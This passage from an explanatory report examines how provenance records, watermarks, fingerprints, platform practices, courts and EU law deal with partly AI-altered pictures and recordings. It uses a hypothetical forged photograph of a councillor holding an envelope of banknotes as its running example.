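  binding     hash of the press photograph

MANIFEST 2, signed by the AI editor
  ingredient  press photograph (parent)
              history: manifest 1
              check on opening: passed
  opened      press photograph
  edited      source type: composite with trained model
              altered region: rectangle
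                left 400, top 550, width 250, height 120
              description: "Object in hand replaced"
  binding     hash of the envelope picture
```

Both manifests travel with the file, but the original press photograph normally doesn't. A viewer therefore cannot check the photograph against the hash in the camera's manifest, according to C2PA's explainer. The editor made that check when it opened the photograph and recorded the result. A viewer can still confirm that the camera signed manifest 1, but has to rely on the editor for the link between that manifest and the picture on the screen.

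If the press photograph came from an older camera that adds no credentials, the editor would list it as an ingredient without a history. Checking software would report its provenance as unknown rather than report an error, and the rest of the record could still be valid.

This rule lets people use old photographs, but it leaves a gap. If someone paints banknotes into a scanned print with a tool that keeps no records, then brightens the result in an editor that supports Content Credentials, the file gets a valid history. Its entries are true, but they list only an ingredient of unknown provenance and a change of brightness, not the added banknotes.

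C2PA's explainer is more generous about such gaps. According to the explainer, if someone crops a picture with an unsupported tool and a later tool signs the result, the later signer "implicitly attests to the crop action". That makes sense for a newspaper whose picture editor compared the crop with the original before signing, but little sense for an editing program that received a cropped file and had no way to detect what was missing.

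### Source types

C2PA's July paper sets out four source types from IPTC's vocabulary for work that involves generative AI or a person's edits.

| Source type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained algorithmic media | A model made all of it, without existing media as a primary input | The councillor and the street, generated from a written description |
| Composite with trained algorithmic media | A model augmented, corrected or enhanced existing content | The folder becomes an envelope |
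| Composite synthetic | A mixture of elements, at least one of them from generative AI | A campaign poster that combines the press photograph with a generated skyline |
| Human edits | A person made the change | Someone paints the banknotes by hand |

The second label would be the same if a model had only removed grain from the press photograph, so a reader who sees the label still needs to find out what changed.

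The paper's examples also apply the labels inconsistently. A model's enhancement of an existing picture has the label for wholly generated media, but a model's removal of a tree from a photograph has the composite label. The first label may describe only the new material that the model supplied, but software that reads it without the preceding "opened" entry could report an enhanced photograph as entirely synthetic.

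A forger might also generate a picture of an envelope separately and paste it into the photograph. The record would then contain "opened" and "placed", with the envelope as a second ingredient. If the envelope had no manifest of its own, the editing software could label it as AI-made only if it had that information from another source.

### Marking the altered part

C2PA calls the rectangle in the councillor's record a *region of interest*. It covers 250 × 120 pixels (30,000 in total) and contains the 20,000-pixel envelope and some of the hand around it. Scored like a localiser's mask, it has an IoU of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. An honest editor can therefore locate the edit with one line of text, which localisers mostly failed to do on regenerated pictures. A polygon that follows the envelope's outline could score even higher.

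The same method works for other media:

| File | How the record can locate the AI-made part |
|---|---|
| Picture | A rectangle, circle or polygon, in pixels or percentages |
| PDF with structure tags | A path to the text, such as paragraphs 3 to 5 of section 1 |
| PDF without tags | A page number and a rectangle on that page |
| Sound | Start and end times, and optionally a single track |
| Video | Times or frame numbers, combined with an area of the picture or a single track |

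In the council's survey report, an AI writing tool could point to the paragraph that contains the invented survey. In the altered phone call, a speech editor could record that AI replaced the words between 31.0 and 32.5 seconds. For a region of a picture, percentages are more useful than pixel coordinates because they remain correct when somebody resizes the file.

A region can also have a written description, which helps document the removals that detectors struggle to find. In C2PA's example of the removed tree, the rectangle marks where the tree stood and the description records that it was there.

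C2PA recommends including this region data where a tool can record it precisely, but a record is valid without any of it, because some tools don't work on clearly defined areas. Instruction-based editors often don't, since they work without an outline. If such an editor also redraws the street, a rectangle around the envelope correctly shows where the meaning changed but leaves out most of the changed pixels. A better record would mark the whole picture as altered and explain in the description what the tool replaced.

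### Disclosing the model and the prompt

Version 2.4 also has a separate *AI disclosure* statement, which a tool can attach to an action or an ingredient. The statement must include the type of model, and can also include the model's name, a link that identifies it, the scientific field and the level of human oversight. C2PA's example of an oversight level is "prompt-guided", meaning a person steered the model with written instructions.

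For the councillor's picture, the disclosure might name the image model and its version and show that a person prompted it. That could help an investigator who wants to ask the model's provider for its logs. It would be much less useful to a voter, who wants to know about the folder.

The user's prompt would be more revealing. A manifest can list an AI model's inputs as ingredients, including reference pictures, settings and the prompt. If it contained "replace the folder with an envelope of banknotes", the person who typed that would find it difficult to blame the software. But tools do not have to store prompts. Because prompts can contain personal information, C2PA advises tools to get the author's consent before storing them, which someone making a smear would presumably refuse to give.

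### Does a valid credential show that the picture is true?

The envelope picture is a counterexample. Its history is complete, both signatures are valid, the edited region is recorded accurately and the file hasn't changed since the editor signed it, but the picture shows an envelope where the councillor was holding a folder.

C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true, accurate or factual. A successful check shows that the record is well formed, that nobody has altered the record or the file since signing, and that the signer's certificate is on a trusted list. The word "authentic" can cause confusion, though. C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, and its explainer describes an icon that tells users the file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". The envelope picture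 is authentic by that definition, but few voters would understand the icon that way.

A camera's unedited file isn't necessarily true either. The photographer could have staged the scene, or handed the councillor an envelope a moment earlier.

Everything beyond the integrity of the file depends on whoever or whatever made the statements:

| Statement about the envelope picture | What it rests on |
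|---|---|
| The file is the one that the AI editor signed | The hash and the signature, provided that nobody stole the key |
| A camera took the original photograph | The camera's signature, and the editor's check when it opened the photograph |
| A model made the change | The editor's report |
| The change was inside the rectangle | The editor's report, which anyone with the press photograph can test |
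| The edit happened at a certain time | The clock of the device that ran the editor |

A claim separates the statements that the signer created from those it only gathered from elsewhere, and C2PA attributes only the ones it created to the signer. The signer is usually software or hardware using its maker's certificate. The core specification doesn't cover personal identity, although extensions do. The AI editor's signature on the envelope picture would therefore identify the tool but not the person who asked for the banknotes.

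An honest signer can also be wrong. If a bug makes editing software label every AI edit as a human edit, the signatures on those false records will still be valid. A dishonest signer can write any history, and it will pass the check if the signer's certificate is on the list that the viewer's software uses. Removing the signer from that list protects later viewers but not people who have already believed the picture.

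Some researchers think these problems rule out serious uses for now. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short summary of a longer technical study, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. That seems too sweeping if "relying on" includes using a credential as one piece of evidence among several. A newspaper that finds a rectangle over the councillor's hand knows where to look, even if it would be rash to print anything based on the record alone. The advice is sound for anyone inclined to treat a valid signature as conclusive, which is more dangerous when records are missing or misused.

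### A signed copy of the capture: Apple Reference Image

A C2PA history can list every edit without giving the viewer the original picture. In September 2026 Apple introduced a feature that preserves a signed version of what the camera recorded. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA systems attach their information too late, after the phone's software has processed the picture, so an attacker who controls the operating system could alter the image before it is signed and viewers would have no way to notice.

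Apple Reference Image is an optional camera mode on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. It works as follows:

1. The camera sensor restarts in a restricted mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. Each sensor has its own private key, which it generated in the factory.
2. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom boundaries and focal length.
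3. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple's servers, one that it obtained before the photograph and one that it requests afterwards.
4. The phone stores the signed bundle as a "digital negative", which the photographer can later choose to "develop".
5. To develop it, the phone sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. They check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, convert the data into a viewable picture and sign the result with Apple's key.

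The timestamps replace the phone's own clock, which its owner can change. Phones fetch a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average. If the photographer's phone fetched one at 13:58, took the picture at 14:07 and fetched the next at 14:09, the record would prove that the picture was taken between 13:58 and 14:09. If the phone had no signal from 9:00 to 18:00, the window would be nine hours. According to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), if the system can't verify the earlier timestamp, it uses 31 March 2026 instead, because the feature did not exist before then.

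The photographer ends up with an ordinary picture, which anyone can edit, and a fixed reference image. If the press photographer had used this mode, a newspaper could publish the reference image beside the envelope picture, and readers could see the folder without having to trust the AI editor's record of its changes. But the photographer must turn the mode on before taking the picture and later provide the reference image. Viewers also need an Apple device running the company's 2026 operating systems to see that an image is a reference image.

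Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS, whose colleagues began building tools for verifiable photography about fifteen years ago, called the design the most reliable approach so far to showing what a camera captured (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). He also praised it for not requiring photographers to identify themselves and for letting Apple revoke a picture, or every picture from one sensor, if it discovers a fraud.

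Gregory's main technical question concerns photographs of screens. A forger could display the envelope picture on a good monitor and photograph it with an iPhone 18 Pro. The sensor would sign the pixels correctly because it received that light. Apple's servers use an AI model to score whether the raw data looks right for an Apple sensor, but Apple keeps the model's workings private, and Gregory found nothing in the technical paper about whether it checks for screens. Because the photograph would come from a genuine sensor, a test of the sensor alone might not catch it.

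Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which uses C2PA, addresses this attack. Its "3D verification" checks whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the system works only for still pictures. It would not expose a staged scene with a real envelope, because the envelope is also three-dimensional.

Gregory's other reservation is about the probabilistic part of the system. Unlike a signature check, Apple's score is an estimate, and a sensor whose pictures drift too far from the expected pattern could have all of them revoked. In *Apple's Verified Photography System*, Schneier (2026) quotes Apple's explanation that its revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took which photo, without access to the pictures. A reader of his blog worried that someone could deliberately compromise a journalist's phone to invalidate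 the journalist's evidence. Apple's design makes this difficult because the keys are in hardware, but people would still have a motive to try.

The private record also affects anonymity. Apple says that an outsider cannot tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. Schneier's summary says the system can verify this, but that appears to be mistaken. Apple itself must be able to connect a sensor with its photographs to revoke them. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers also said the guarantee of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. A photographer also has to develop the negative before sharing it. Apple's support page, as quoted by another of Schneier's readers, warns that an undeveloped negative may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame, including anything outside the zoom.

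### Proofs that only permitted edits took place

Newspapers usually crop and shrink a picture before publishing it, and either step breaks the match with the camera's signed hash. Under C2PA, the newspaper's software signs a new manifest that lists the crop, but readers have to trust the newspaper that the list is accurate. Cryptographic methods can let readers check the crop without trusting the newspaper or seeing the original.

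The method uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a short piece of data that shows a calculation was correct without revealing all of its inputs. For a cropped version of the press photograph, the proof would establish two facts together:

- The newspaper has a picture with a valid signature from the camera.
- Cropping that picture at the stated coordinates gives exactly the published pixels.

A reader's software checks the proof against the published picture and the camera's public key. It never receives the parts outside the crop, so a bystander the newspaper cropped out for privacy stays hidden. Someone who had changed the folder into an envelope could not produce such a proof, because no crop of the signed photograph contains an envelope.

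The proof takes more computation when the original is larger. To show that the signature covers the hidden picture, the newspaper's computer has to prove that it calculated the hash correctly over every byte, which takes far more work than calculating the hash. PhotoProof, a system that Assa Naveh and Eran Tromer presented in 2016, handled pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, a total of 16,384, which is fewer than the councillor's envelope contains.

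VerITAS, which Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh described in 2024, made the method work for 30-megapixel pictures, or about 90 megabytes of raw data. It uses a new kind of proof for signatures over large amounts of hidden data. When the signer was a device with little computing power, such as a camera, generating a proof took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 on rented Amazon servers. When the signer could do more of the preparation, a proof took just over three minutes and cost $0.13. Checking a proof took less than a second either way.

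A news agency that published 200 pictures a day would need about 43 hours of server time and $108 a day at the higher figure, or about 10 hours and $26 at the lower one. A large agency could easily afford either. The 13-minute wait for a proof is a greater problem for breaking news, although the agency could publish first and add the proof later. It could also run many proofs at once.

The method suits edits with a fixed formula, such as cropping, resizing or converting to greyscale. In principle, a proof could also show that a tool changed only the rectangle around the councillor's hand, so a reader could check this instead of relying on the editor's report. Generative edits are much harder to prove, because a proof that a particular model produced the envelope would have to cover the billions of calculations inside that model. The reader would then know that the model had run correctly.

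Like the Associated Press's rules, such proofs also allow crops that can mislead. If a colleague was handing the councillor the folder in the press photograph, cropping out the colleague would make the councillor appear to be taking council papers without permission, and the proof would still be valid.

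## What can be inferred when the record is incomplete

Few pictures have a complete signed history, and even fewer have a proof that only permitted edits were made. *Partial provenance* is a record that covers only some of a file's history or only some of its parts. Anyone who relies on such a file has to consider why the rest of the record is missing, because the reason is often innocent.

### Four gaps

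The record may start after a picture has been altered. Suppose the press photographer's camera adds no credentials, and the newspaper signs the picture at 16:00. The signature can reveal later changes, but someone could have edited the envelope into the councillor's hand at 15:00. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A reader would need to know what the newspaper checked before it signed.

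A screenshot, a file conversion or an upload can also remove a complete record, although the newspaper may still have a copy on its own server.

An ingredient, meaning a file used to make another file, may have no recorded history. Suppose someone pastes an envelope of unknown origin into a digitally signed photograph of a person in a coat on a street, and the only dispute is about the envelope. The record still supports the street and the coat, but it offers no support for the envelope.

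The record may also be wrong because of a stolen key, a software fault or a dishonest signer. This gap is the hardest to notice because the file appears to have a full history.

### What platforms do with credentials

In October 2025 reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that no platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to click to open the description that contained the disclosure.

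A larger test a year later found more labels but much the same loss of records. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools on 21 September 2026. Free checking tools could find a signal in 15 of them. The researchers posted the files from an empty account and checked them after 24 hours. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, or 36 of 59 uploads in all.

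They then downloaded the files wherever the platform allowed. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could read. TikTok consistently attached new credentials to the files it had labelled, and YouTube did so for some. A platform can therefore read a file's record and show users a label, yet still provide copies without the file's history. The test used wholly generated files from a single account, so it does not show how platforms treat a photograph with one altered region. But if a platform strips the manifest, any rectangle recorded there around the councillor's hand is lost too.

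A platform can fail to read a record that is still in the file. IPTC examined a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator and concluded that Instagram apparently looked for ordinary IPTC metadata but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both but missed the more complex C2PA entries that Google writes.

Google Messages on Android now shows these histories too, for pictures, video and sound, according to Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*. If a record shows an edit but not whether the tool used AI, the app displays a notice that the file "may have been edited by AI tools". This is a sensible way to present partial provenance because it separates the known edit from the unknown method.

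### Rejoining a file to its record

A newspaper can prepare for the loss of its credentials by storing a copy of each manifest and hiding an identifier in the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes the idea, which works as follows:

1. The newspaper's software embeds an identifier in the pixels as a watermark and stores the manifest in a database under that identifier.
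2. A platform removes the manifest from the file, but the watermark remains.
3. A reader's software extracts the identifier and retrieves the stored manifest.
4. The software calculates the hash of the reader's copy and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

Another method uses a *fingerprint*, a short code that software calculates from a picture's appearance. Unlike ordinary hashes, fingerprints of similar pictures are similar, so the software can search a database for the nearest code. Fingerprinting doesn't require altering the picture, so a newspaper can fingerprint its old archive. However, a search may return the wrong picture.

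Step 4 distinguishes an exact copy from an altered one. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) counted 60 combinations of results for a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint, each of which may pass, fail or be missing. The 20 combinations that justify high confidence are those in which the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash. A fingerprint alone never justifies high confidence. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only the high-confidence results, and that companies reserve the others for forensic investigators.

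This advice would hide the result that matters most for a mixed artifact. Suppose the newspaper watermarked the press photograph before someone spliced in the envelope. The watermark might survive in the other 98% of the picture and lead back to the newspaper's record, but the hash would not match. The mismatch alone proves little, since recompressing the picture would also cause one. But if the record includes a thumbnail of the press photograph, the reader can see the folder. A bare warning that the hashes differ could mislead people, as Young and colleagues fear, but two pictures side by side would be much harder to misread.

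The matching itself is imperfect. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available methods on the same files. The detector for Adobe's TrustMark, a family of image watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of pictures that had none. If only one picture in 100 carried the mark, about six flags in seven would be false even at the lower rate, because unmarked pictures would far outnumber marked ones, as in the newsroom's check for Nano Banana edits. The researchers advise checkers to test for the specific identifier they expect. A newspaper looking for copies of its own photograph can do that more easily than a reader with an unfamiliar picture.

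In the fingerprint test, with a limit of one wrong match in ten million comparisons, the best method recognised 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one whose licence allows commercial use recognised 65.0%. That limit can still be too loose for a big database, because a lookup would produce 0.1 wrong matches on average among one million pictures and ten among 100 million. Most of the wrong matches in the test came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue. Press photographers also take near-identical pictures, so a search might return a frame taken two seconds later, when the councillor had put the folder down.

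Using both watermarks and fingerprints helps, since they fail on different files. In a joint test, 69% of the image copies were recovered by at least one of them. But adding a watermark changed ISCC, a standard fingerprint, so much that 62% of the pictures no longer matched their originals. A newspaper that uses both should therefore calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

### Whole files and marked regions

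A watermark can lead back to a record without showing which part of a picture AI made. According to *Where is the Watermark?* (2025), most image watermarking methods cannot check one region separately. OpenAI, which adds Google's SynthID to its pictures and sound, tells users that a detected watermark means one of its tools probably processed the file. The watermark does not show how much the tool changed, or whether it was editing something the user had uploaded.

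Two watermarking methods made finer marks possible. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal, which can locate marked speech to the nearest sample, or 1/16,000 of a second. If the speech editor in the councillor's phone call had marked only its own output, a detector could pick out the 24,000 samples that contain "did agree". *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) introduced the Watermark Anything Model, which gives every pixel a score and can read several different messages in one picture, so an envelope from one AI tool and a skyline from another could each carry its own mark.

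Both of these put the mark in the AI-made part, so they depend on the cooperation of whoever supplies the editing tool. With a *tamper-locating* watermark, the photographer or newspaper instead marks the whole original, and damage to the mark shows where somebody later changed it. This needs no cooperation from the forger, but someone has to mark the picture in advance.

Watermarks confined to one region of a picture are still fragile. In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods against 55 kinds of change to the picture. The best method, MaskWM, tolerated blurring, compression and changes of brightness, but it lowered picture quality the most. Cropping and rotation did much more damage. A generative edit aimed elsewhere in the picture could erase the message, because the model also redraws pixels outside its target. Messages in smaller regions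 survived less well, which is a problem for an envelope that covers 2% of a picture. Yao and colleagues consider current methods too brittle for reliable commercial use.

Watermarks that locate tampering also have trouble when a model regenerates the whole picture. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) tested an established method, EditGuard. Its F1 for locating the change fell from about 86% on partial edits to 34% on fully regenerated pictures, and the share of pictures whose owner it could identify fell from 99% to 0.08%. The paper's own method, PAI, reached an F1 of 80% on the regenerated pictures but 66% on ordinary retouching, where EditGuard did better.

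*VeriOrigin* (2026) attempts to identify a file's source, locate the altered area and recover the original exactly, all in one system. The full integrity check works only if the file arrives without lossy compression, though the system can still identify the source and locate tampering after compression. Since platforms routinely recompress uploads, the exact check would often be unavailable for disputed copies.

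Text has the least room for a watermark. OpenAI now watermarks ChatGPT text in the EU by slightly adjusting the model's random choices between words. In OpenAI's test, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 69.0% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones. The company has since strengthened the signal for languages in which detection was weaker. The EU's code of practice does not require marks in outputs below 200 tokens, about 150 words, and the invented survey sentence in the council's report has only 12. If a model copies the report's other 988 words unchanged, it has almost no choices in which to hide a watermark.

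### When the record is wrong

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures with Content Credentials. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera could put a valid signature on a picture that was not a genuine capture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon told customers that it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon also decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers lost their certificates too, because nobody could tell from a signature alone whether a picture was genuine.

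*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that, months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November, Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature on an AI-made demonstration picture as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, showed the same signature as invalid, and neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes checks for revoked certificates optional, for privacy reasons.

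Genuine files can also wrongly fail a provenance check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* describes a picture from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. Expired certificates can cause this, so a failed check is a reason to ask why it failed before anyone alleges tampering.

The Microsoft report warns that a record can mislead even when every entry in it is accurate. For example, someone makes a trivial AI edit to an authentic picture, and the editing tool correctly records that it used AI. A checking service then reports only that AI made or modified the picture, and the public concludes that the whole scene is invented. Young and colleagues call this a *reversal attack*, a term that also covers AI-made pictures that pass as authentic. They recommend showing where the edit was made, with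 a thumbnail of the earlier version, so that people can judge whether it mattered. That would work for an edit spliced into a corner of the picture, provided that the record survives the upload.

### "No record, so suspicious"

If camera makers, newspapers and AI companies all attach credentials, a picture without any might seem suspect. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, argues that AI systems should base important decisions, such as those on insurance claims, only on authenticated pictures. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells authentication technology. The proposal is about which pictures to accept, but it could easily lead to treating the rest as probable fakes.

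Whether that step is justified depends on how many genuine pictures carry records. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 pictures are altered and that 30 of those carry a record, leaving 70 without. The table shows how the chance that a picture without a record is altered changes with the share of genuine pictures that carry one.

| Genuine pictures with a record | Genuine pictures without one | Altered pictures without one | Chance that a picture without a record is altered |
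|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 70 | 7% |
| 30% | 630 | 70 | 10% |
| 60% | 360 | 70 | 16% |
| 90% | 90 | 70 | 44% |
| 99% | 9 | 70 | 89% |

If 2% of genuine pictures carry a record, a missing record lowers the chance that a picture was altered from 10% to 7%, because altered pictures are more likely than genuine ones to carry a record. A missing record is grounds for suspicion only when genuine pictures carry records more often than altered ones do. Even if 90% of genuine pictures carry a record, a picture without one is still more likely to be genuine than altered.

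The situation in December 2026 is probably much closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Canon, for example, launched its signing system in May 2026 with two camera models and aimed it at news organisations (Canon, 2026). Most photographs come from devices that don't sign them.

When uploading removes records, the chance that a picture without one is altered moves back towards the share of altered pictures overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are altered and 90% of the genuine ones leave the camera with a record, but uploading removes 95% of all records, whether the pictures are genuine or altered. Then about 860 genuine and 98 altered pictures have no record, and the chance that one of these is altered is about 10%, the same as before checking for a record. On a platform that strips every record, a missing record is no evidence either way.

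The 30% includes pictures from people who edit openly and leave the record in place, but a forger would remove it. If none of the altered pictures carried a record, the chance in the 90% row would rise from 44% to 53%.

Which row applies also depends on who took the picture. If a news agency's cameras sign everything and the agency delivers files directly, an unsigned picture that claims to come from its staff deserves suspicion. An insurer that accepts photographs only through its own signing app can reason the same way, which is the best case for Ibrahim's proposal. A bystander's picture from an old phone belongs in the top row, even if professionals' pictures belong in the bottom one. Young and colleagues worry that audiences will come to distrust anything without credentials, including pictures from people who document human rights abuses without such tools.

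The opposite inference, that a file with no AI mark is genuine, is just as weak. OpenAI's *Content provenance* tells developers to treat a "not detected" result as an absence of evidence, since the file may have lost its mark or come from another company's model. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a C2PA manifest as evidence, but its absence as no evidence either way.

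### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the phrase *liar's dividend* for the benefit liars get from the existence of fakes. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope that enough people believe the claim.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) reports their five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal from a written report or a video, and some then saw the politician's denial. Some denials stressed that nobody could know what was true, and others rallied supporters against hostile opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, and they worked better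 than an apology or silence. They were largely ineffective when participants had seen video.

That is reassuring for recordings, but the experiments took place before today's video editors existed, and people may trust video somewhat less now. Audiences can also become too sceptical. In two earlier experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that the videos they saw were fake, including the real ones.

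A mixed file lets a liar back up a denial with a real trace of AI. Suppose the press photograph had really shown an envelope of banknotes, and a reader used AI to sharpen a shop sign in the background before sharing it. The councillor could run that copy through a checker, publish the "AI" result and call the picture a fake. The result would be correct, because AI had altered the sign, but it would not show that the envelope was fake. Schiff and colleagues did not test denials backed by a genuine trace of AI, which might well persuade more people than a bare denial.

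A blurry but genuine video showed a lone protester sitting in front of security forces during the protests that began in Iran in late December 2025. Someone sharpened a still from it with AI, and government supporters used the signs of AI to dismiss the scene. Young and colleagues warn that people use AI detector results against authentic content, and cite Mahsa Alimardani's essay in The Atlantic on doubt as a weapon in Iran.

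The answer to such a dismissal depends on how the edit was made. If the edited shop sign was spliced into the original photo, the envelope's pixels are still the camera's, and a record or mask showing that only the sign was changed is a good reply. If the model regenerated the whole picture, the councillor has a fair point, because the envelope was redrawn too. A detector that flagged this copy would also be correct, as with the regenerated pictures that set off forensic networks. Only the photographer's original or another picture of the moment could then settle the matter. People who share evidence would do well to publish the unenhanced version alongside any sharpened one.

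### Authentication in court

American courts set a low threshold for admitting a picture or recording. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party who offers an item must produce enough evidence "to support a finding" that it is what that party claims. It can be enough for a witness who was there to testify that a photograph fairly shows the scene. The jury then decides how much to believe. The rule doesn't require a signature or a complete file history, so partial provenance rarely keeps a picture out by itself.

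This threshold makes it hard to benefit from vaguely suggesting that a file is forged. In a 2023 California lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk were authentic, and argued that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they actually said.

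Enhanced recordings cause a different problem, since everybody agrees that the underlying file is genuine. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington State murder case, the defence offered a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. A forensic expert for the prosecution testified that the software had added and removed information, and the enhanced frames contained about 16 times as many pixels as the originals. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version because the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted the method, and because he expected a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked. The original video remained available as evidence. The court could separate the recorded material from the AI-made material only because the original still existed.

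In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video in which a witness appeared to testify. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a blurred face and repeated expressions, and concluded that the video was a deepfake. She found that the plaintiffs had submitted fabricated evidence and permanently dismissed their case. The decision is a strong deterrent, but it is weak evidence that judges can spot fakes, because this one was crude. A good lip-sync of two words in a genuine interview would have none of those faults.

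Federal rule-makers have considered two changes, and neither was in force in December 2026. Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the remaining steps mean the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It might cover an enhanced video like the one in *Puloka*. It does not deal with forgeries, because nobody who offers the councillor's envelope picture as a real photograph would describe it as machine-generated.

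The other proposal, a draft Rule 901(c), is directly about forgeries. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely authentic than not. In 2025 the advisory committee on evidence rules kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

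The draft's two steps suit the problem of missing records, since someone who could point only to a missing signature would probably fail at the first. They are harder to apply to an item that AI fabricated "in part." A trace of AI in the shop sign could count as evidence of partial fabrication, and the photographer's side would then have to prove that the picture is authentic even though nobody had touched the disputed part. Judges could avoid this by asking whether the alleged change affects the fact the picture is supposed to prove, much as the Supreme Court did with Janet Malcolm's quotations.

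## Labels for partly AI-made content

Most people see disputed pictures while scrolling, and a label may be the only help they get in judging them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, says the question of why to label AI content is often overlooked. In 2024 Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein, Adam Berinsky and David Rand distinguished two possible aims of labelling, which are to tell people how a file was made and to warn them that it may mislead.

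For a wholly generated picture of a news event, a label about AI use and a label about deception are nearly equivalent. No camera recorded the scene, so knowing that AI made the picture is a good reason not to believe it. When a picture is only partly AI-made, the label "AI edited this picture", like a detector's "yes", fits a harmless touch-up as well as the envelope, and does not fit banknotes painted by hand. A label about deception would sort these cases correctly, but whoever applies it has to know what the councillor was holding. Software can apply a label about AI use without any knowledge of the scene, which largely explains why lawmakers and platforms prefer it.

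### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the makers of AI systems (providers) and their professional users (deployers). Providers must add machine-readable marks and offer a way to detect them. This duty covers files that mix human and AI material, apart from standard edits. Deployers must visibly disclose that a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered, at the latest when a person first sees or hears it. According to the European Commission, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need a tool to find it.

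Both duties began on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amendment that gave some providers more time (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Deployers got no extension. A ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes also took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, even if they still circulate.

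The maximum fine for breaching either duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower amount is the maximum. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a design studio with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including the councillor, can complain to the national authority.

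### Is the councillor's picture a deepfake?

The Commission's July guidelines break the Act's definition of a deepfake into four conditions, and a file has to meet all of them:

1. The content closely resembles its subject. The edited picture does, since most of it is the press photograph.
2. The subject exists, or plausibly could. The councillor exists, and an envelope of banknotes could have been in that hand. The Commission's example of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower fails here.
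3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. The picture shows several of these.
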